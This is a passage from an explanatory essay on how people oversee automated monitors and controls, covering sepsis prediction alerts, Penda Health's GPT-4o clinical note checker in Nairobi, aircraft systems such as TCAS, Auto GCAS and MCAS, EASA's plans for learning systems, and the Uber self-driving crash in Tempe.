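Suppose that staff properly examine 80% of flagged patients at the middle threshold. They reach about 18 of the 22 with sepsis. If the lower threshold more than doubles the number of alerts and staff then examine only 40% of flagged patients, they reach 16 of the 40 with sepsis. The hospital finds slightly fewer cases even though the monitor flags more of them. These response rates are invented, and real ones depend on staffing and on how much work each alert creates. To choose a good threshold, a hospital therefore has to measure what its staff do with the alerts as well as the model's accuracy.

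The harm from an ignored alert falls on the patient, who usually doesn't know there was an alert. False alarms can also hurt patients if they lead to unnecessary tests or antibiotics, though a doctor who realises the mistake can stop the drugs. Organ damage from untreated sepsis is much harder to reverse.

### The second version

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. All four were already using it, and the first version kept running silently for comparison. The second version did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

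The model's correct alerts also tended to come before the staff suspected sepsis. The researchers dated suspicion from a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test. The alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. An hour or more is enough time for a clinician to examine the patient and order a blood test, and it is far more time than many human supervisors of machines get.

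False alarms remained a serious problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. Michigan had the lowest value, even though the second version had the same specificity there (83%) as the first version did in 2021 and almost twice the sensitivity. Only 4.1% of the patients in the new analysis had sepsis, compared with 6.6% in the old one. At the old rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced a positive predictive value of about 20%.

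Those figures count each patient once, which makes the model look better. Patients at Michigan received a median of 93 scores each, and one high score before the onset of sepsis was enough to count as a success, even if it came days earlier. When Wong and colleagues instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Hospitals can greatly reduce the total by suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, the researchers found, but this wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

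The right threshold also varied widely. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed far more patients without any sign that something was wrong. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first. Training the model locally makes it less likely that every hospital shares exactly the same fault, but each hospital then has a somewhat different model and needs to test it for itself.

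### Whether the alerts save lives

Accuracy studies like these can't show whether patients do better. Two other sepsis monitors have more encouraging results. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) evaluated one of them, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), at five hospitals.

The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death for every 30 patients. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a 4.5-point reduction among patients whom the system also marked as high risk.

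But every patient in this comparison had an alert. The study compared fast responses with slow or absent ones, so it can't show how many patients would have died without TREWS. The fast responses weren't assigned at random, either. Clinicians may have responded faster on quieter wards, or to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, and statistical adjustment can only remove recorded differences. Several of the researchers also disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS. The study still makes it plausible that acting quickly on a good alert saves lives.

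*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring the effect of installing a monitor. The study compared patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego before and after nurses there began receiving alerts from a model called COMPOSER. Among the 6,217 patients, the in-hospital death rate after the change was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, a relative fall of 17%. Patients were also more likely to receive all the recommended treatments, which suggests how the alerts might have helped.

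This design includes patients whose alerts nurses ignored, so it avoids the main weakness of the TREWS comparison. But anything else that changed at the same time, such as staffing or the mix of infections, could account for some of the improvement, and the period after the change lasted only about five months. Even if nothing else changed, there is considerable uncertainty about the size of the improvement, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.5 points.

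A randomised trial can deal with both problems. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran one with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which then used Epic's first model. They sent alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, and those in the other group after 3.0 hours. The trial was too small to show whether alerts prevent deaths. It suggests that a fairly poor model can help when its alerts reach someone ready to act on them, and that an accuracy study alone would have led us to dismiss the model too quickly.

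### What the absence of an alert means

Staff learn something from an alert, and they may also find its absence reassuring. In the example of 1,000 stays, the first Epic model raised no alert for 819 patients. About 95% of them didn't have sepsis, compared with 93% of all the patients. Without an alert, a patient's risk was 5.4% rather than 6.6%, a difference that shouldn't change what a nurse does.

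Some patients get no alert because they have no usable score. Epic advises against using the second version's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These were between 9.8% and 30.1% of patients with sepsis, with the highest share at Michigan. If we include them, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan before onset, not 60%. On a screen that shows only alerts, clinicians can't tell a patient without a score from a patient with a low one.

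Radpour is right that an imperfect monitor can still add safety if its misses are independent of the staff's. Suppose staff would notice 80% of sepsis cases by themselves and a monitor independently flags 33%. The share of cases missed then falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.67, or about 13%.

This gain disappears if staff become a little less watchful with patients who have no alert. If they notice 70% of those cases instead of 80%, the share missed is 0.3 × 0.67, which is back to about 20%. Staff and software also probably don't miss cases independently, since patients with unusual symptoms are hard for both to identify, and a model that uses antibiotics as a predictor partly copies the doctors' judgment. Radpour also considers shared errors the most dangerous kind, and names uncritical deference to the machine as one cause. A hospital can have both this problem and alarm fatigue, because nurses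 may ignore the alerts they get and still feel reassured when they get none.

### When treatment changes the data

A sepsis alert is supposed to change what happens next, which makes it hard to check whether the alert was right. A meteorologist can check a forecast by seeing whether it rained, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

Doctors who respond to the 22 true alerts in our example might treat five of the patients so early that they never develop sepsis. Those five patients' records would then look like those of patients who were never in danger. An analyst would count 17 true alerts out of 181 and conclude that the positive predictive value had fallen from 12% to 9%, even though the five missing cases were ones the alerts had helped prevent. If the hospital then retrained the model on those records, the model would learn that similar patients are at low risk. It could stop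 flagging them, and future patients would lose the early treatment.

The data can also make a monitor look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually can't have doctors review hundreds of thousands of records, so they identify sepsis by a rule. Wong and colleagues' rule required signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, which they inferred from orders for a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both as a precaution. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the record will then show a case of sepsis that the model predicted. The rule also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats, so they don't count as missed cases.

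These errors push in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the records alone which is larger. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, and its alerts replaced older ones, so they weren't an entirely new influence. Both facts make a large distortion less likely. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

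A hospital can solve much of this problem by running the monitor for everyone but showing its alerts to only a randomly chosen half of the staff. The other half provide a record of what happens when nobody sees the alerts. Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, did this with a language model.

### A second reader for clinical notes in Nairobi

Clinical officers provide most of the care at Penda's clinics. They train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. They treat everything from infants' fevers to high blood pressure, often without a senior colleague to consult. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work.

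The first version was an assistant. Officers clicked a button when they wanted feedback, which they did in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025, Penda turned it into a monitor that ran in the background of every visit.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the new version worked. Whenever an officer finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, the software sent the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returned one of three colours with a reason and a suggested action. Green meant no concerns and appeared as a tick. Yellow appeared as a bell that the officer could open or ignore. Red opened a window that the officer had to acknowledge before continuing, but they could then leave the decision unchanged.

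Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it. The check also had to be fast for the same reason, which is partly why Penda chose GPT-4o.

Penda set the thresholds by writing instructions and examples for the model. For instance, missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history initially triggered so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the standard, even though the alerts were reasonable. Hospitals make the same compromise with a sepsis score, but Penda's thresholds are written in words, and nobody can plot their effect on a curve in advance.

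Michigan Public (2026) describes the tool at its best. An officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound while listening to an infant's heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She credited AI Consult and said she would have missed it on any other day. GPT-4o had no access to the heart sounds, so the discovery still depended on Njeri listening with her stethoscope.

### Fewer errors once coaching began

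Penda randomly gave half of its officers access between 30 January and 18 April 2025. For the others, the software recorded its alerts without showing them. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

From March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Errors were so common that these reductions were large in absolute terms. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, so the tool prevented one such error for every 14 visits. Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. Of the patients reached by phone, 3.8% in the AI group said they were no better, compared with 4.3% in the other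 group.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the results on errors. The doctors judged written notes, and AI Consult prompted officers to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

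The results depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. In February, the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert still unresolved. Officers who could see the alerts were hardly more likely to fix the problem than officers who couldn't, although Penda's reviewers found the alerts generally sound.

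Penda then appointed respected officers at each clinic to coach their colleagues, discussed cases in which an alert had helped, and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other, although the model hadn't changed. We can't attribute the whole drop to coaching, because Penda had also rewritten the software after finding in the first month that responses arrived too slowly. The new version returned them in under three seconds on average, which made it less likely that a warning would appear after the patient had left, when the officer could no longer act on it.

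One infant died during that first month after a visit for vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but Penda couldn't establish whether the officer saw them. In the group without access, a young adult with chest pain also died after a visit in which the software had recorded several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Korom and colleagues considered both deaths potentially preventable. Two cases are too few to estimate how many lives the tool would save, but they show that a correct alert can't help a patient unless someone sees it and acts on it.

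Penda added green ticks because officers who saw nothing kept waiting in case an alert was still coming, but an officer could wrongly take a tick as approval. The doctors found a treatment error in 33.6% of the visits that ended with a green result for treatment, and a diagnostic error in 20.5% of those that ended with a green result for diagnosis. Treatments left in red had a higher error rate, 68.1%, so the colours were still informative.

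Officers in the AI group also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which at least one first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed in the other group. They may have been learning better medicine, or learning to write notes that the software wouldn't flag. Either would be evidence against the common worry that automation weakens people's skills, at least over eleven weeks. Officers still had to make each decision before the model commented on it, which probably helped.

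### The trial that followed

Three of Penda's researchers then worked with academics in Kenya and Britain to test whether patients benefited. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

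Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction partly because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Neither result clearly shows that the tool helped or that it made no difference.

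As in the earlier study, the written work improved. Independent doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the officer had used AI Consult. The tool didn't significantly change whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, or how often they found high blood pressure.

Officers still often disregarded the alerts. The doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors considered the officer's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. But they also rated 4.2% of the alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so requiring officers to follow every alert would have created new errors.

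The trial introduced no extra incentives to use the tool, so it is a better guide than the earlier study to what an ordinary clinic could expect. It may have underestimated the effect. It began in the same company four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that officers at the same clinic could also pass on what they had learned, and that Penda's existing quality checks left less room for improvement.

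A larger difficulty is that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the officer does. The researchers had planned a trial with enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from software that officers could ignore. Later simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths.

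## Aircraft systems that warn the pilot and systems that take the controls

Penda's clinical officers could acknowledge a red alert and carry on, and they often did. Aircraft designers have given some systems more authority. A ground-proximity warning alerts the pilot to a danger, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) instructs the pilot how to escape one. Two other systems move the aircraft's control surfaces themselves. One stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground, and the other played a central part in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

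All four systems are conventional automation. Engineers wrote their rules, and none of them contains a model that learned from data. This makes it easier to separate the effects of giving a system the authority to act from any problems with machine learning.

### A warning and an instruction

Airlines began fitting ground-proximity warning systems in the 1970s. Early versions measured height above the ground with a downward-pointing radio altimeter and sounded an alarm if the ground was approaching too fast. They gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. In 1979, the crew of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight heard the alarm about six seconds before they hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica. Newer versions compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn up to about a minute ahead.

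The pilot still has to believe the warning and pull up. A false warning usually causes nothing worse than a needless climb, but too many false warnings cause the same alarm fatigue seen in hospitals.

The TCAS unit on each aircraft sends radio queries to others nearby and estimates the time to their closest approach, roughly by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two aircraft that are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 30 seconds. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The two units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The coordination therefore relies on both crews following their instructions.

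One crew did not follow its TCAS instruction on the night of 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. At almost the same time, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), he repeated the instruction 14 seconds later, and the crew acknowledged it and obeyed. Both aircraft were now descending, and they collided about half a minute later. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, records that all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

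The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, points out that American rules required pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, while the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organisation (ICAO) did not address the question. The investigators found ICAO's rules ambiguous, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, and criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, more widely than anyone else. The danger had already been shown in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS.

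The Überlingen collision happened because humans could overrule a machine, a freedom people often treat as a safeguard. The controller's screen didn't show him what TCAS had advised, and the Tupolev's crew couldn't know that the Boeing was descending on a TCAS instruction. Only the two TCAS units had the instructions for both aircraft. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, wrote that the system's philosophy "provides only one procedure" after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. ICAO later made this explicit in its rules. The pilot still has to move the controls but has hardly any decision left to make. On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself.

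### Why the F-16's system waits until the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Warnings had not solved the problem. Burns, a member of the US Air Force's development effort, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed despite earlier safety systems. Her team concluded that a successful system had to be able to take control.

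The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Space Daily's *NASA Pioneered Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Operational*, the system calculates the time left before impact and then triggers an autopilot manoeuvre. In this manoeuvre, the F-16 rolls upright and pulls up hard.

Its engineers ranked three requirements:

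1. Do no harm. The system should manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing ground collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among the design priorities. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that pilots switch off any system that constantly interferes with normal flying, after which it protects nobody. A needless pull-up can also distract or disorient the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

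Waiting is how the system avoids nuisances. Consider an F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, about 490 knots. It loses 125 metres of height every second, so from 1,000 metres it would hit flat ground in eight seconds. If it pulls up at n times the force of gravity, it follows an arc with a radius of roughly

r = v² / ((n − 1)g)

where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At n = 5, the radius is about 1,590 metres, and the aircraft loses r(1 − cos 30°), or about 213 metres, before it levels out. The pull-up can therefore start as late as 1.7 seconds before the aircraft would have hit the ground. A real system needs extra margin for errors in the map and for the time it takes to roll upright.

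Eight seconds before impact, the dive may well be deliberate, since pilots dive at targets and pull out low. At two seconds, hardly any pilot who was awake and aware of the ground would still be diving. The prediction of a crash is much more reliable at that point because the pilot has had six more seconds to pull out and has not done so.

A warning system can't wait as long as one that takes the controls, because the pilot needs time to hear the alarm, understand it and react. It has to sound the alarm while the pilot may still be about to pull up anyway, so it will produce more false alarms. A system that takes the controls can therefore be less of a nuisance, if it can act faster than a person and its designers use the extra time to wait.

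Over 22 years, more than 40 pilots used a test F-16 to evaluate prototype systems for avoiding the ground and other aircraft. The tests included more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight.

The system entered service in 2014. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness during a training exercise and could not have responded to a warning. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* counts this as the fourth confirmed rescue. By July 2018, more than five F-16 pilots had credited the system with saving their lives, according to Kamlet (2018), in *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation*. A rescue usually saves the aircraft as well as the pilot. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, cites an official forecast that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the service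 life of the F-35 fleet. The rescues are convincing individually, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive, but they don't show how often the system pulls up needlessly.

### MCAS and the response Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tend to push the nose up further when the aircraft is already flying nose-high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

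On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Soon after take-off from Jakarta, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain could stop it with the electric trim switches on his control column, which also move the stabiliser. But MCAS started again five seconds after he released them, because the sensor reading was still wrong. Boeing had limited how far a single activation could move the stabiliser, but repeated activations could add up, and MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting for them until he handed the controls to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

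A sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond, and the crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. But they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed. NDTV reported that the two accidents killed 346 people.

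Boeing had assumed that if a system like MCAS moved the controls when it shouldn't, the pilots' response would be "immediate and appropriate", in the words of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), quoted by Air101 (2019). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines this assumption and how several alerts at once affect pilots. KALW (2019) reports that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had evaluated how the combination of alerts might affect pilots' ability to recognize what to do first.

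In the accidents, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off other alarms. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings were unreliable. The pilots had to work out that the stabiliser was the urgent problem while several alarms indicated other problems.

The assumption mattered because engineers rate a failure partly by what the crew can do about it. A failure that pilots can easily correct is rated less severe, so it requires fewer safeguards, and a second sensor may be judged unnecessary. Overestimating how well pilots will respond can therefore justify building an aircraft with less protection. The NTSB also faulted guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. One of its seven recommendations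 to the FAA was that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure could cause.

Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing maintained the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. Boeing had some grounds for this, because the day before the Lion Air crash another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. But that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, and Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. A procedure is a poor basis for a safety assessment if some crews may not find it in the few minutes they have.

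Boeing's redesign dealt with the machine as well as the pilots. MCAS now compares both sensors and doesn't act if they disagree substantially. It activates only once per event, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. These changes come close to the F-16 engineers' first requirement, to do no harm.

### The cost of a mistake and the time to correct it

| System | What it does | Cost of a mistaken alert or action | Time left to the pilot |
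|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warning | Sounds an alarm | A needless climb and less trust in the next alarm | From a few seconds to about a minute |
| TCAS | Instructs the pilot to climb or descend | A needless change of height, possibly towards a third aircraft | About 15 to 35 seconds |
| Auto GCAS | Pulls the aircraft up | An unexpected, violent manoeuvre and perhaps a spoiled mission | Almost none before it acts |
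| Original MCAS | Pushes the nose down, repeatedly | Possible loss of a healthy aircraft | Seconds between activations, amid other alarms |

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the harm that an intervention would prevent, and C the harm that a mistaken intervention would do. Intervening is worthwhile on average if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that p must exceed C/(C + L). If a false alarm does a thousandth as much harm as the accident it might prevent, the system should sound it whenever p exceeds about 0.1%. If a mistaken action does as much harm as the accident, p has to exceed 50%. The formula leaves out alarm fatigue, which raises the threshold for warnings.

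Auto GCAS acts when p is close to 1 and L is the loss of the aircraft and its pilot. MCAS usually helped the aircraft handle correctly in an unusual manoeuvre, but a mistaken activation near the ground could destroy it. C was therefore larger than L, and acting required more certainty than one unchecked sensor could provide.

The two cases also differ in whether the pilot has to act quickly. The F-16's system steers the aircraft away from the ground without the pilot's help, whereas the 737 MAX pilots needed time to counteract their aircraft's system. A short interval is tolerable if the automation responds, but not if its designers rely on a person to respond in time.

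### Europe's plans for AI that learns

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on rules for aircraft systems that learn from data. Soudain's *EASA Concept Paper* (2024) divides these systems into three levels according to who decides and acts.

At Level 1 (assistance), the system may inform or advise, but a person makes and carries out every decision. One example is a cockpit system by the Spanish company Kairós that helps crews compare options. Applicants would have to show that the system gives its user a reliable explanation, with the right amount of detail and early enough to use.

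At Level 2 (teaming), the system can choose and carry out actions, but the person keeps full oversight, can override it at any time and remains accountable. The designers may fix the division of tasks in advance (Level 2A) or let it change during the flight (Level 2B). For example, the system might manage the speed during a descent while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude. At Level 2B, applicants would also have to show that the pilot and system can communicate and maintain a shared understanding of the situation.

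At Level 3 (advanced automation), the system has full authority. A person monitors it remotely at Level 3A, and nobody does at Level 3B. According to a blogger's summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's latest draft proposes two ways to oversee such systems. A person could intervene remotely when the system raises an alert, or a separate system could do the monitoring in place of a person. The first option depends on the system detecting its own problems, which MCAS could not do.

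Some evidence is necessary at every level. EASA (2026) expects applicants to show that a system performs reliably under its declared conditions, that its training data represent those conditions, and that somebody will monitor its performance in service. The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

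EASA also grades each system by how severe a failure would be. In the 2024 guidance, it said it would initially exclude machine learning from functions in the two most critical grades. The same blogger reports that the latest draft would let a system qualify for a grade one step lower if it demonstrably makes flying safer, but never where a failure could be catastrophic.

Grading by severity could repeat Boeing's mistake if applicants assume that pilots will catch the system's errors. EASA seems aware of this risk, as it suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The answer will depend on the evidence applicants must provide, and a simulator test that leaves out the other alarms would not be enough.

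None of this was binding by September 2026. EASA had published its first formal proposal, with general standards for Levels 1 and 2, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA published the draft guidance on Level 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August, but it had not yet proposed any rules for that level.

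## Self-driving cars with and without a human supervisor

Cars have a scale similar to EASA's levels, but older. SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the car industry, first published its scale of driving automation in January 2014. It sorts systems by who drives and who has to take over when something goes wrong, not by how well the system drives.

| Level | What the system does | Who must notice trouble and take over |
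|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver, or brakes briefly in an emergency | The driver, who does all the driving |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver, at any moment |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, at any moment and without a prompt |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam | The person in the driver's seat, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within a defined area and set of conditions | The system, which must reach a safe stop by itself |
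| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | The system |

At Level 2, the car may steer, accelerate and brake for an hour without a mistake, but the driver has to watch the road throughout because the system can fail without warning. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away until it alerts them to take over. A Level 4 car needs nobody inside, as long as it stays within the area and conditions its developer has chosen.

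Prototypes don't fit the scale well. A company developing a Level 4 car usually puts an employee behind the wheel during tests, and that employee has the same job as a Level 2 driver. The 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, is an unusually well-documented example of how this arrangement can fail.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

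| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
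| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the impact but failed to predict her path. It estimated where an object was heading from the object's type and past positions, but it discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object. A single position doesn't show speed or direction, so the software treated her as either standing still or moving along the lane, as a car or bicycle normally would. Her last few positions would have shown that she was crossing the road.

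The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently recognised the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers, because its operators met them routinely, its training covered them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when only hard braking could help. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second if avoiding a crash required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. Uber intended the delay to give the software time to recheck the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

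After the pause, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that would prevent the crash. If hard braking could only soften the impact, the software would instead sound an alarm and slow the car gently. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber restricted the brakes because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The engineers of Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, had the same worry and also made their system wait. But Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself once it is nearly certain, while Uber's software left the emergency to a person who had a fifth of a second to respond.

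In this kind of emergency, Uber's modified car was probably more dangerous than the standard Volvo. The standard car had collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing company, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

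### Why the operator didn't brake

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again 1 second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, enough to prevent the crash.

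Prosecutors later charged the operator, not Uber, though little in her record at the company suggested she was a bad employee. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award a few months earlier. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road without incident. The NTSB saw her distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which grows when a system seldom fails.

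Uber had also made the car harder to supervise and did little to check that operators were doing their job. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. A camera filmed her, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Other violations probably went undetected, because Uber usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation.

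The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking drugs.

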